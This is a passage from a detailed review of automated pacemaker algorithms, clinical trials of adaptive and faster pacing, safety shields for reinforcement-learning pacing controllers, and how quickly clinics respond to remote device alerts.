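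*In silico closed-loop system for the assessment of cardiac pacing algorithms* (Mercati, Biasi and colleagues) describes Abbott's version of AV-interval hysteresis, called Ventricular Intrinsic Preference. At set intervals, the device extends the AV interval for a few cycles. If it senses a natural beat, it withholds the ventricular pulse and keeps the longer interval until the ventricle next needs pacing. This is called hysteresis because the AV interval depends on what happened in the preceding beats.

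This search gives a result almost as quickly as a capture test, since a natural beat either comes within the longer wait or doesn't. It is harder to know whether the patient benefits from the longer wait. *Accelerated atrial pacing reduces left-heart filling pressure* notes that an abnormally long delay between the atria and ventricles is associated with poorer ventricular filling and higher pressures. A routine designed only to pace the ventricle less often could accept such a delay as a success.

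The search can also start an arrhythmia called pacemaker-mediated tachycardia. It occurs in patients whose hearts conduct poorly from the atria to the ventricles but can still conduct in the opposite direction. Mercati and colleagues reproduced a published case in a computer model that joined a two-dimensional simulated heart to a simulated DDD pacemaker. They gave the pacemaker an AV interval of 180 ms and an atrial refractory period of 275 ms after each ventricular beat. In one run, they extended the AV interval by 150 ms for a single cycle:

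1. The simulated pacemaker waited 330 ms after an atrial beat. No natural ventricular beat came, so it paced the ventricle.
2. The AV node, the tissue that normally carries the beat from atria to ventricles, needs time to recover after each signal, here 280 ms. A pulse after the usual 180 ms would probably have found the node still recovering. After 330 ms the node was ready, and the pulse travelled backwards into the atria.
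3. The pacemaker sensed this returning signal as a new atrial beat, waited 180 ms and paced the ventricle again.
4. That pulse travelled backwards too, and the loop kept itself going.

If the backward trip takes 300 ms, each cycle of the loop lasts 480 ms and the patient's heart beats 125 times a minute at rest. The model's upper rate limit of about 130 would cap the loop's rate but not stop the loop. Each step in the loop follows the ordinary rules of DDD pacing.

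Mercati and colleagues then varied the extension from 50 to 200 ms and the node's recovery time from 240 to 420 ms. The longer the node took to recover, the larger the extension could be before the loop began. They suggest using a smaller extension, or switching the search off, in patients whose node recovers quickly.

This advice is sensible but hard to follow in a clinic, because doctors seldom have all of these measurements for one patient. The model also simplifies the AV node, and nobody has checked its predictions against patients. It is much better at explaining how the arrhythmia can start than at predicting who will get it.

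Another possible remedy is a longer atrial refractory period. Raising it from 275 to 325 ms would make the pacemaker ignore a signal that returns after 300 ms. But the refractory period and the AV interval would then total 505 ms, so the ventricles could no longer follow every atrial beat at rates above about 119 a minute. Many pacemakers instead detect the loop and break it by lengthening the refractory period for one cycle. This limits the harm from the search, but the arrhythmia has to start before the device can respond.

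### Adaptive resynchronisation and the AdaptResponse trial

The largest test of automatic timing comes from cardiac resynchronization therapy (CRT). Many patients with heart failure have left bundle branch block, in which the electrical signal reaches the left ventricle late and the two ventricles contract out of step. Conventional CRT paces both ventricles. But in patients with normal AV conduction, the right ventricle contracts on time without pacing, and pacing it may do some harm.

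Medtronic's AdaptivCRT routine chooses which chambers to pace as well as when. According to the American College of Cardiology's *AdaptResponse* (2023), the device paces only the left ventricle when AV conduction is normal, and times the pulse to coincide with the natural contraction of the right. When conduction is slow, it paces both ventricles and keeps adjusting the timing.

*Adaptive versus conventional cardiac resynchronisation therapy in patients with heart failure (AdaptResponse)* (Wilkoff, Filippatos and colleagues, 2023) compared adaptive with conventional CRT at 227 hospitals in 27 countries. The patients had left bundle branch block, normal AV conduction and an ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) of 35% or less. The researchers randomly assigned 1,810 patients to adaptive CRT and 1,807 to conventional CRT, and followed them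 for a median of 59 months. Medtronic funded the trial.

The main outcome was death from any cause or treatment for worsening heart failure. By five years, the estimated rate was 23.5% with adaptive CRT and 25.7% with conventional CRT. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the two groups over time, was 0.89. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.78 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with a rate from 22% lower to 1% higher with adaptive CRT. The investigators had stopped the trial early because an interim analysis showed it was unlikely to demonstrate a benefit.

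A later analysis looked more favourable, but its comparison wasn't fair. Patients whose devices paced only the left ventricle at least 85% of the time had a hazard ratio of 0.71 against the whole conventional group, while the others had one of 1.02. Reaching 85% requires steady AV conduction and a regular atrial rhythm, and patients with both might have done better with either treatment. The conventional group also included patients without them. *Optimizing outcomes from cardiac resynchronization therapy* describes similar gains in subgroups of an earlier trial, which as a whole had shown only that adaptive CRT was no worse than timing set using ultrasound.

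*Adaptive versus conventional cardiac resynchronization therapy in asian heart failure patients* (2025) reports another, smaller trial of the routine, in 171 patients in eight countries who had a less pronounced conduction delay. After six months, 77% had improved with adaptive CRT and 80% with conventional CRT, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results give modest support for letting a device manage this kind of timing. Thousands of patients lived for years with a device that kept changing how it paced them, and they did about as well as patients in the conventional group. Problems with the implanted system occurred in 25.0% of the adaptive group and 24.3% of the conventional group. AdaptResponse doesn't show that continuous optimisation makes patients live longer or stay out of hospital, but if it saves staff from setting the timing by hand, that may be reason enough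 to use it.

The trial also did not isolate the effect of automation, because the two groups differed in which chambers the device paced as well as in whether it adjusted the timing automatically. A trial of automation alone would have to give both groups left-sided pacing and let the device control the timing in only one.

### The dispute over faster pacing

Doctors disagree about the target heart rate, especially in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF), in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but is too stiff to fill properly. Doctors long tried to slow the heart in these patients to give it more time to fill. Two randomised trials instead raised the heart rate, and their results differed.

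*Effect of Personalized Accelerated Pacing on Quality of Life, Physical Activity* (2023) describes the myPACE trial at the University of Vermont. Its 107 patients had HFpEF or early signs of it, and already had pacemakers that keep the ventricles in step. The researchers randomly assigned 50 patients to a personal resting rate calculated from height and ejection fraction, while the other 57 kept the usual 60 beats a minute. Over a year, the median heart rate was 75 in the group with personalized rates and 65 in the other.

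Patients in the faster group improved from 26 to 9 on a heart-failure questionnaire, where lower scores are better, while the usual-care group worsened from 19 to 27. Pacemakers recorded 47 more minutes of activity a day in the faster group and 22 fewer in the usual-care group. Atrial fibrillation fell by 27% relative to usual care. The faster group started with worse scores, so some of its improvement might have happened anyway, but that doesn't explain why the usual-care group got worse.

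RAPID-HF tested rate response during exercise. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic implanted pacemakers in 29 patients who had HFpEF and chronotropic incompetence. Each patient spent four weeks with rate-responsive atrial pacing and four weeks without it, in random order, with a four-week break in between. Pacing raised the peak heart rate by 14 beats a minute, but the heart pumped 24 ml less per beat, so its total output did not rise significantly. Oxygen use at the point where exercise becomes hard to sustain was nearly the same, at 10.7 ml per kilogram per minute with pacing and 10.4 without. Six patients had complications related to the device.

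Komp, Boggaram and colleagues suggest that the trials' results differ because the best rate is highly individual, which would favour a device that learns. The commentary *Rate-adaptive pacing in heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* gives a simpler explanation, which is that myPACE changed the resting rate while RAPID-HF changed the exercise rate. It also cites a planned sub-analysis of myPACE, in which rate response added nothing to the benefit of a higher minimum pacing rate. This explanation fits the evidence better. The best rate may well vary between patients too, but two trials that changed different settings can't establish that.

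Longer follow-up of myPACE has made the benefit of faster pacing less clear. AJMC's *Patients With HFpEF May Benefit From Accelerated Cardiac Pacing* (2025) reports 15 adverse events in the faster group and 33 in the other over about four years, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 87 patients who kept their assigned rate, there were 5 events in the faster group and 31 in the other. But patients who feel unwell at 75 beats a minute may ask for a lower rate, and excluding them makes the faster setting look better than it should.

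*Hemodynamic and Functional Outcomes of Rate‐Adaptive and Physiologic Pacing in Heart Failure* (Jagannatha, Yobel and colleagues, October 2026) combined eight reports covering 380 patients, some of whom appeared in two reports. Paced patients could walk about 73 metres further in six minutes than patients with usual care, but peak exercise capacity did not differ significantly. The review mixes several pacing sites and methods, and one study carries 99.6% of the weight in its calculation for a blood marker of heart strain. The pooled averages are therefore a weak guide to which rate a pacemaker should set.

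Larger trials are under way. *Accelerated pacing rates to improve exercise tolerance, quality of life* (Howie, Dziano and colleagues, 2026) describes PACE-UP, an Australian trial that will compare resting rates of 75 and 60 beats per minute in 160 patients and measure their peak oxygen use after a year. ELEVATE-HFpEF compares personalised pacing with little or no pacing, and enrolled its first US patient in September 2025, according to Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2025). It aims to enrol 700 patients in 13 countries, according to a registry summary on Syfrah. *Cardiac implantable electronic devices in heart failure* (Žižek, Mrak and colleagues, 2026) classes personalised faster pacing in HFpEF as investigational until such trials report.

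### What a pacemaker can check for itself

Doctors can sometimes measure directly whether a pacing rate suits a patient's heart. Howie and colleagues describe a study in which doctors paced 75 patients at increasing rates during a procedure for atrial fibrillation, using a sensor to measure pressure inside the heart. Pressure in the left atrium fell by 2.3 mm Hg at each patient's best rate, typically around 100 beats a minute, but rose above its resting level near 130. Faster pacing also slowed AV conduction, so the best rate depends partly on the AV interval, and a routine that adjusted one without the other could choose a poor combination.

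An ordinary pacemaker has no such pressure sensor. It can record activity, breathing and arrhythmias, and a few models measure the heart's mechanical work more directly. MicroPort's *our therapies* describes a sensor, SonR, that measures how strongly the left ventricle contracts and uses the result to set the timing between chambers. A stronger contraction is only indirect evidence that the patient will feel better or live longer.

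The activity figures from myPACE suggest that a device could conclude little from one patient's activity. Daily activity rose by an average of 47 minutes in the faster group, with a standard deviation of 67, and fell by an average of 22 minutes in the usual-care group, with a standard deviation of 35. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a quarter of patients in the faster group became less active, and about a quarter in the usual-care group became more active. A device that judged the new rate by its patient's activity would often have been wrong, because a sore knee or a cold winter can affect activity more than the pacing does. A learning controller that used activity as its reward would face the same problem.

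Repeated comparisons in the same patient might help. Howie and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 20 patients spent four weeks with their minimum pacing rate set to 80 beats per minute. Their walking distance and quality of life improved, but the gains disappeared after they returned to their previous setting. A pacemaker could in principle alternate between rates and average the results. At four weeks per setting, it would complete about six comparisons a year, whereas Abbott's capture routine measures its threshold three times a day.

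## Pacemakers that learn, and the rules that constrain them

A device that alternated between two pacing rates and kept the better one would be learning, though very slowly. Reinforcement learning generalizes this method, and much of the research on it in simulated pacemakers is about how to stop the controller from trying something dangerous.

### State, action, reward and exploration

Komp, Boggaram and colleagues describe the method in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is the information available to the controller at a given moment, such as the time since the last atrial beat or the accelerometer reading. The action is what the controller does next, and the reward is a number that rates the result.

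Suppose a controller chooses a resting rate of 60, 70 or 80 beats a minute each morning, and its reward is the patient's minutes of activity that day. It stores an estimate for each rate and updates it every evening:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

If α is 0.1, the estimate for 70 beats a minute is 100 minutes, and the patient is active for 140 minutes at that rate, the estimate rises to 104. A small α slows learning but limits the effect of one unusual day.

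On most days the controller picks the rate with the highest estimate (exploitation), and on perhaps one day in ten it picks a rate at random (exploration). Without exploration, it might never retry a rate that got a low estimate because the patient had flu that day.

This controller is model-free because it stores only estimated rewards. A model-based controller also builds an internal model of the patient and tries out sequences of actions on it. Komp, Boggaram and colleagues note that model-based learning usually needs fewer trials in simple environments but much more memory and computation. In an implant, it would therefore reduce the number of experiments on the patient but drain the battery faster.

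The danger comes from exploration. Komp, Boggaram and colleagues give the example of a controller that searches all possible rates and tries 200 or 10 beats a minute. Even the modest controller above would pace at randomly chosen rates for about 36 days a year. That may be tolerable between 60 and 80 beats a minute, but a single trial of a pulse voltage below the capture threshold could make a pacemaker-dependent patient faint before the controller had learned anything useful.

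Rule-based capture tests explore too, but the backup pulse makes that fairly safe. Nothing comparable can undo a day at the wrong heart rate.

One way to protect patients is to finish the learning before the device reaches them. *Design of Cardiac Pacemaker Controller Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Sagbas, Orbay and Demir, 2025) uses reinforcement learning at the design stage to choose the parameters of a conventional controller, which corrects the heart rate according to the size, duration and trend of the error. *Sliding Mode Control of Cardiac Rhythms in the Sinoatrial Node* (2026) instead recommends continuous learning. Its simulated controller, which does not use reinforcement learning, keeps updating a statistical model of the heart to adapt to differences between patients and changes within one patient. Continuous learning is more useful if the patient's disease progresses, but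 nobody can test a final version of the controller in advance because it keeps changing.

### Turning lightheadedness into a number

A doctor knows roughly what it means to keep a patient from feeling lightheaded, but a pacemaker needs a definition that it can calculate from its own signals. What the controller learns would depend on the definition chosen. Komp, Boggaram and colleagues list several events that could count as failure: pacing the atrium too slowly, the ventricles not reaching the desired rate, or a sudden drop in heart rate at the upper rate limit.

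Komp, Boggaram and colleagues call the next step, attaching a number to the definition, reward translation. The controller can then do exactly what is rewarded and still harm the patient. For example, they describe a device that avoids lightheadedness by pacing so fast that it causes chest pain.

Suppose, for example, that the controller loses one point for every minute in which the heart beats more slowly than the activity sensor indicates it should. The controller could avoid every penalty by pacing at the upper limit all day. The designer could add a penalty for fast pacing, but the controller might still score well if the patient felt too ill to get up, because the sensor would rarely indicate a higher rate for someone who hardly moves.

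An ordinary pacemaker cannot detect chest pain, so designers cannot make the obvious fix of adding a penalty for it. Brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease present a similar problem. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (Carter, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier learning controllers relied on biological signals that doctors cannot measure in patients. A simulated patient can supply any signal the designer wants, so a reward that works well in simulation may depend on a signal that a real device cannot measure.

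Writing the reward as a small state machine, called a reward machine, can make the goal more precise. The machine tracks what has happened and assigns rewards accordingly. It can reward a ventricular pulse that follows an atrial beat after the right delay and penalise the same pulse at another moment. Komp's dissertation, *From Text to Life* (2024), develops ways to derive such machines from formal requirements, and warns that errors in the objective can lead to flawed training and incorrect operation. The method works best for timing rules, which a pacemaker can check directly. It helps much less with goals like "the patient feels better", because the pacemaker lacks a measurement for them.

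### How a shield works

A shield is a separate rule-checker that stops a learning controller from breaking a safety rule. It can either give the controller a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or review the chosen action and replace it if it would break a rule. Komp, Boggaram and colleagues stress that either type must stay in the device after training ends, because the controller may still meet a situation its training did not cover.

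They give an example with two rules for the AV interval:

1. The AV interval of a paced beat may not be shorter than the most recent natural AV interval.
2. The AV interval may not be longer than the maximum allowed for a paced beat.

The minimum prevents the device from pacing over a natural beat that is about to arrive, and the maximum prevents it from waiting too long for one. Suppose the last natural interval was 180 ms and the maximum is 250 ms. An atrial beat arrives at 0 ms, and the signal to the ventricles is blocked on its way:

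| Time after the atrial beat | Allowed actions | If the controller chooses otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 120 ms | Wait | The shield withholds the pulse |
| 210 ms | Wait or pace | No conflict is possible |
| 250 ms | Pace | The shield delivers the pulse |

The controller can therefore choose any moment from 180 to 250 ms. If a natural ventricular beat arrives at 190 ms, the device withholds its pulse, and 190 ms becomes the new minimum for the next paced beat.

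Both kinds of shield produce the same pulse here, but the controller can learn different things from them. If a shield replaces a bad action and the controller receives the full reward for what happens next, nothing in its training discourages the bad action. The designer can penalize each replacement or offer the controller only allowed actions.

Even these two rules can conflict. If a patient's last natural interval was 280 ms, the minimum rule forbids a pulse before 280 ms and the maximum rule requires one by 250 ms. The designer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. For a pacemaker-dependent patient, it should almost certainly be the maximum rule, since a slightly early pulse does less harm than a missing one.

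The "most recent natural interval" can also be months out of date. If a patient's conduction failed completely in March, the device could still be using a March value in June.

### From a written specification to a shield

The two rules come from work that began with Boston Scientific's 2007 specification. The specification omits the company's proprietary algorithms and is written in ordinary English, which a computer can't check directly. In *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements*, Dole, Gupta and colleagues (2023) translated its requirements for DDD pacing into a formal logic and used that to build a shield.

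Their logic, duration calculus, describes how long conditions last. A lower rate limit of 60 beats a minute, for example, could be written as:

□(⌈¬V⌉ ⇒ ℓ ≤ 1000)

Here V is a ventricular beat or pulse, and ℓ is the length of a time interval in milliseconds. Under the formula, no interval without V may last longer than 1,000 ms.

Software then converts each formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and with clocks that start, pause and reset as events occur. No algorithm can answer every question about automata with pausable clocks. Dole and colleagues avoid this problem by using the regularity of the heartbeat. Each atrial beat restarts the pacemaker's timers, and every timer has a limit, so the automata only need to cover stretches of bounded length. A computer can always find the answer for these stretches, although the calculation may take a long time.

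The method finds the allowed actions by treating pacing as a game between the pacemaker and the heart. An action is safe only if the pacemaker can keep meeting the requirements afterwards, whatever the heart does. This makes a shield stronger than a simple range check, because it also excludes actions that break no rule themselves but leave the device with only rule-breaking options later.

The researchers checked their automata on two difficult scenarios, and the automata behaved correctly in both. In one, a ventricular signal appears suspiciously soon after an atrial pulse, and the device must deliver a safety pulse at the end of a short window. In the other, the device must hold back a ventricular pulse until the upper rate limit permits it. There were too many automata to combine into a single machine, so the researchers ran them side by side. Correct behavior in two scenarios is far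 from proof that the whole translation is right.

### The simulated heart block

Dole and colleagues then trained a controller on a simulated heart with 3:2 block, in which every third atrial beat fails to reach the ventricles. An ordinary pacemaker supplies the missing beat at a fixed time that may not match the patient's rhythm, and some patients can feel the difference. The researchers wanted the controller to time the beat close to when the heart would have produced it.

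They relaxed one requirement of the DDD specification so that the controller could pace at any time within the AV interval, not only at its end. The rest of the specification served as the shield, so it contained far more than the two rules that Komp, Boggaram and colleagues describe. The controller's state included the last ten AV intervals, and its reward depended on how closely it matched the heart's natural rhythm. The simulated heart sped up or slowed down at random.

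In a run of 5,000 time points, the ordinary pacemaker delivered every pulse after a fixed delay of 15 time points. The learned controller usually paced two time points after the natural beat should have come. In one stretch, atrial beats at 834 and 859 led to natural ventricular beats seven time points later, at 841 and 866. The atrial beat at 884 led to none, and the controller paced at 893, two time points after the natural beat was due at 891.

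The researchers built the two-point delay into the reward to keep the device from pacing over natural beats, so the delay does not show that the controller weighed the patient's interests. The controller did learn to predict when the missing beat was due, which is a narrower achievement. When the natural interval was six time points, it paced at nine instead of eight, because a pulse at eight would have broken the upper rate limit.

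In many cycles, the controller issued a command to pace immediately after an atrial beat, during the blanking period, and the shield blocked it. An observer who saw only the delivered pulses would have wrongly concluded that the controller would behave well without the shield. A log of blocked actions would be useful in any real device.

The experiment was also small. In the stretch above, atrial beats come 25 time points apart, so 5,000 time points hold roughly 200 atrial beats, which a patient's heart produces in a few minutes. The controller had to supply only about a third of the ventricular beats. That is enough data to show that the idea can work, but too little to show that it works reliably.

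Dole and colleagues suggest freezing the controller after training, so that it no longer learns once it is in a patient, while keeping the shield active. They did not test a frozen controller separately. A frozen controller could still adjust its pulses to the patient's rhythm, because its input includes the last ten AV intervals. It would do so by a fixed rule, much as the dynamic AV interval does in existing devices, but it couldn't correct that rule if the rule suited the patient badly.

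### What zero errors can show

Writing formal requirements by hand is slow and prone to error. In 2024, Komp, Srinivas and colleagues therefore tried to learn them from 11,000 simulated traces, which are records of heart and pacemaker events over time. They found no wrong pulses among 10,735.

When a test finds no errors in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 10,735 pulses, this is 0.028%. A patient paced at every beat receives 86,400 pulses a day, so even this low rate could mean up to 24 wrong pulses daily.

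| To show, with 95% confidence, fewer than | Error-free pulses needed |
|---|---|
| 24 wrong pulses a day | about 10,800 |
| 1 wrong pulse a day | about 260,000 |
| 1 wrong pulse a year | about 95 million |

A computer could easily simulate 95 million pulses, but the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the test resembles real use. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Errors tend to cluster in unusual situations, such as a run of early beats, and a controller could fail every time in a situation that the simulation never produces.

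The paper gives the total as 350,000 time steps, but the rows of its results table add up to 300,000. If the other 50,000 steps contained pulses at the same rate and no errors, the upper bound would fall only to about 0.024%, and the main conclusion would barely change. The discrepancy would matter more if those steps contained errors.

The researchers also extracted a state machine from the trained neural network. This offers much stronger evidence than counting pulses. A state machine has a limited number of states and fixed transitions between them, so an engineer or a program can check every transition and find a wrong response to a rare sequence of events, even if no test run ever produced that sequence. Nobody can check a neural network this way, because its behaviour is spread over thousands of numbers.

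The inspection is reliable only to the extent that the extracted state machine matches what the implant runs. If the implant ran the original network, its behavior could differ from the state machine's in some rare case, so it would be safer to run the state machine itself. An engineer who compares the state machine with the specification will also not notice a mistake already in the specification.

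### What a shield cannot correct

A shield enforces its specification, including any errors in it. The device in the 25-year-old man whose heart stopped for 10 to 12 seconds at night was working as designed. A shield built from that design would have allowed the atrial capture test to pace through the failed right lead, unless someone had added a rule about the lead. A simple rule against long gaps between ventricular pulses would not have helped either, because the device was sending pulses on time but they didn't capture.

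A shield also depends on the same sensors as the controller. Suppose electrical noise reaches the ventricular channel every 800 ms in a patient with no heartbeat of their own. A device with a lower rate of 60 beats a minute counts each burst as a natural beat and withholds its pulse. The shield registers 75 beats a minute and blocks nothing. Forcing a pulse would protect this patient, but a badly timed pulse can start an arrhythmia in a patient whose beats are real. A device could detect some kinds of noise and enter a fallback mode, but it would need information that the shield's timing rules do not contain.

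This dilemma makes pacing harder than many other uses of shields. A robot arm can often stop moving when its controller is unsure, but a pacemaker's shield cannot treat doing nothing as the safe choice. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management*, a 2026 review, points out that intervening too much in an arrhythmia does harm, while intervening too little or too late can kill.

Finally, a shield permits any setting that breaks no rule. If a clinician-set range allows 60 to 130 beats a minute, a controller with a bad reward could pace a resting patient at 125 for weeks. The clinician could limit this harm by narrowing the range to 60 to 80, but the controller would then have less room to improve on the clinician's own choice. Designers could ease this trade-off with rules about duration, such as allowing 125 beats a minute for an hour but not for a day.

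The shield of Dole and colleagues has to be safe whatever the heart does, which can make it overcautious. For environments whose behaviour is unknown, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates from experience how likely each outcome is and builds a shield that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. As the estimates improve, the shield can permit more. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the shield keeps the system safe with high confidence both during and after learning.

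The method assumes that the chance of each outcome depends only on the present state and the action, which is a problem for a pacemaker. A heart attack or a new drug can change how a heart responds to the same pulse, and the old estimates would then give false confidence. The method might suit a stable patient over a few weeks better than an implant that has to last ten years.

### Testing the device together with the heart

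A pacemaker changes the signals that it later measures, so testing it on recorded heart signals can miss faults that a test with a responding heart would reveal. Paoletti, Patanè and Kwiatkowska (2017) show how much this matters for a rule-based design in *Closed-loop quantitative verification of rate-adaptive pacemakers*.

Their simulated pacemaker paces only the ventricle and sets its rate from an accelerometer and the QT interval, which is the time the ventricles take to activate and recover. In one simulated bout of exercise, the accelerometer gave a suitable rate for about 20 seconds and then fell behind, and the QT sensor was not accurate until about 25 seconds. Combining the two kept the rate close to the ideal throughout.

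The QT interval shortens during exercise, but it also shortens when the heart is paced faster. The researchers turned off the cross-check between the sensors and made the accelerometer report false activity for 30 seconds in a resting virtual patient. The device paced faster, which shortened the QT interval. It treated the shorter interval as a sign of exertion and paced faster still. In the 90 seconds after the false signal ended, this runaway pacing was 18% to 59% more likely in the model that responded to pacing than in a model that used recorded data, depending on which of three virtual patients they tested. With the cross-check on, the fast pacing stopped.

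The researchers estimated these probabilities through statistical model checking, which uses many random simulations. Unlike a proof, it can miss rare events. They also simulated random oversensing at average intervals of half a second to ten seconds, with 1,000 runs for each patient. More frequent false signals made the heartbeat less regular, both at rest and during activity.

Closed-loop testing is more important when the controller learns. A controller trained only on recordings would have no data on how its own pacing affects the QT interval, and might learn to treat a short interval as reliable evidence of exercise. Because faster pacing also shortens the interval, the controller could keep raising the rate in response to its own pacing. As in pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, an upper limit would cap the rate without ending this loop.

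This approach depends on how well the simulated heart matches real ones. Dole and colleagues deliberately used a simple heart model in their experiment. Paoletti and colleagues fitted theirs to electrocardiograms from three people and also built a pool of ten virtual patients, which is better but still a small sample. Models of pulse strength also need to be accurate. In *Bayesian Calibration of Artificial Pacemaker Models with Device–Tissue Interactions*, Al-Ali, Leguèbe and colleagues aim to calibrate a joint model of pacemaker and heart tissue against experimental data near the capture threshold, where a small error in the model could mean a failed pulse instead of a successful one.

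### Work in animals and people

The recent experiments in living bodies use rules or trained models instead of reinforcement learning, but they still indicate what a learning pacemaker would face.

In *Adaptive blood pressure–modulated atrial pacing in hypertensive HFpEF patients* (2026), Burnam, Sinha and colleagues let software reprogramme implanted pacemakers in patients' homes. Some of the researchers work for BaroPace, which makes the system. Sixteen patients in India with heart failure and high blood pressure spent three weeks with the software active and three weeks with ordinary pacing, in random order. Twice a day, a tablet compared the patient's blood pressure with a target and raised, lowered or kept the atrial pacing rate. It could change the rate by at most 10% at a time and could not raise it above 88 beats a minute.

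Three minutes after each reading, the tablet prompted the patient to report whether they still felt well. If the patient felt worse, the software would halve the change, wait three minutes and repeat the question, then restore the earlier rate if the patient still felt bad. Clinic staff were in the home during the readings. Across 1,320 sessions, no patient reported feeling worse because of a change, and the researchers recorded no adverse events. This is reassuring about small, supervised changes, but nobody saw how well the software would respond to a bad one.

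The software called for a change in 306 of the 682 sessions in which it was active but made only 55, because in the other 251 the rate was already at the limit of 88. With steps of 10%, four high readings in a row, or two days at two readings a day, would take a patient from 60 almost to the limit. Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) averaged 137.5 mm Hg with the software active and 138.6 without it, a difference well within chance. The software was adjusting the rate in response to blood pressure, which the rate hardly affected, so it kept raising the rate until it reached the limit. For the same reason, a learning controller that used systolic pressure as its reward would have had almost nothing to learn from.

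Patients seemed to do better on the faster rate in some respects. Those who had ordinary pacing first lasted 83 seconds longer on a treadmill after switching to the software. But they had already gained 71 seconds during the ordinary phase, and the patients who started with the software kept improving after it was turned off. Practice on the treadmill or a lasting effect of the faster pacing could explain part of this, but the trial is too small to separate the two.

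Another line of work restores the natural link between breathing and heart rate. *Reinstating respiratory heart rate variability improves hemodynamic responses during exercise* (2025) describes an experiment in sheep with heart failure. In six sheep paced in time with their breathing for two weeks, the heart pumped 1.65 litres more per minute than before. Eight sheep paced steadily at the same average rate showed no such increase. The improvement typically began after two and a half days and grew over the first week.

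Because of that delay, a learning controller that evaluated each pacing pattern after an hour, or even a day, would probably have rejected the breathing pattern before it had any effect. Waiting a week for each result would fix this but limit the controller to about 50 tests a year. Ceryx Medical plans to include 54 patients in its human trial of breathing-linked pacing, *Respiratory Sinus Arrhythmia (RSA) Pacing Post-CABG Surgery in Patients With HFrEF*. According to Cedar's *Participant Information Sheet* (2025), the researchers assign patients at random to breathing-linked or regular pacing the day after surgery. Because the pacemaker is temporary, the trial may end too early in each patient to show an effect that takes a week to build.

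A European project comes closer to a pacemaker that learns. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a three-lead pacemaker with artificial circuits that imitate those of the brainstem. Its developers train the circuits to respond to breathing, blood oxygen and blood pressure. The database presents this training as a way to program the device, which differs from learning that continues inside a patient.

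The conference abstract *Hemodynamic patterns of pacing with digital twins of brainstem circuits* (2026) reports tests of such pacing in pigs. As the heart rate rose, the heart's output developed better in pigs with full breathing-linked variation than in pigs with thickened hearts or a previous heart attack. Because the pigs' hearts were in different condition, this comparison gives little evidence of how much the pacing itself helped. The European Society of Cardiology's August 2026 congress included a talk on using the method in heart failure, *Feasibility of pacing with digital twins of brainstem circuits* (2026).

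## Which changes need a clinician's approval

In the blood-pressure trial by Burnam and colleagues, clinic staff were in the patient's home whenever the software changed the pacing rate. Most pacemaker patients are on their own when their device changes a setting, and some are asleep. Whether the device should wait for approval depends on six questions:

1. Can the device measure whether the change worked? It can for capture, but it has no sensor for fatigue.
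2. How soon could a wrong setting harm the patient?
3. Does going back to the old setting also undo the harm? A higher voltage restores capture at the next beat but does nothing for a hip the patient broke in a faint.
4. Is the patient pacemaker-dependent?
5. Does the choice depend on what the patient values? One patient may accept a shorter battery life for easier walks, while another dreads the next operation.
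6. Could a clinician respond before the harm occurs?

Whether a change needs a clinician's approval depends largely on how three lengths of time compare: the time from a wrong change to serious harm (*h*), the time the device needs to detect and undo the change (*d*), and the time the clinic needs to do the same (*c*).

- If *d* is shorter than *h*, the device can act alone.
- If only *c* is shorter than *h*, the device can act first and report.
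- If both are longer than *h*, a clinician should approve the change beforehand.

If the device can't measure the effect, *d* is in practice infinite. Dependence on pacing shortens *h*. A voltage that is too low may never trouble a patient whose own rhythm is good, but a dependent patient would probably faint within about ten seconds. Sometimes the current setting is dangerous, as when a device has lost capture, and waiting for approval causes harm. The comparison also leaves out the patient's values. A safe, reversible change can still give up something the patient cares about, so somebody has to ask the patient.

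### How long clinics take to respond

Several studies have measured something close to *c*, mostly in patients with implanted defibrillators. *Expert Consensus Statement* (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026), written for the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society, summarises two large randomised trials, TRUST and CONNECT. *The MOnitoring Resynchronization dEvices and CARdiac patiEnts (MORE-CARE) Randomized Controlled Trial* reports a third, in 154 patients with CRT defibrillators. *Large Controlled Observational Study on Remote Monitoring of Pacemakers* timed how long staff took to look at pacemaker alerts.

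| Study | What it timed | Median with remote alerts | Median without |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | Arrhythmia to medical response | 1 day | 35.5 days |
| CONNECT | Event to clinical decision | 4.6 days | 22 days |
| MORE-CARE | Event to clinical decision | 2 days | 29 days |
| Observational study | Pacemaker alert to review | 1.18 days | Not applicable |

Remote alerts clearly bring decisions forward by weeks. But these clinics knew that researchers were timing them, so they may have acted faster than usual. A median also doesn't show how long the slower cases took. In MORE-CARE, a quarter of the decisions in the remote group took four days or more.

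In 2023 four heart-rhythm societies published an international consensus on running remote device clinics. They considered it reasonable for a clinic to review and act on high-priority alerts within one business day, a target based on expert opinion. An alert sent at 6 p.m. on a Friday could therefore wait until late Monday, nearly three days, without the clinic missing the target. Most clinics do not read alerts outside office hours, and the societies found no research on whether doing so would help patients. They want clinics to tell patients plainly that remote monitoring is not an emergency service.

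In the international survey *Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices*, 302 of 428 respondents (71%) knew of this advice. Those who knew of it worked in clinics with an average of 1,742 pacemaker patients, compared with 943 for the others, so patients of smaller clinics may wait longer for answers.

Some patients have no working alerts. According to the consensus, up to half fail to activate the receiver that passes on their device's data. Watanabe and colleagues note that leadless pacemakers in Japan sent no automatic alerts as of August 2024, and that patients with several older models had to send their data manually. One of those models was Medtronic's Consulta, the device in the case of the nightly pauses. For these patients, *c* can be as long as the gap between visits, so under "the device acts and reports", the reporting adds little.

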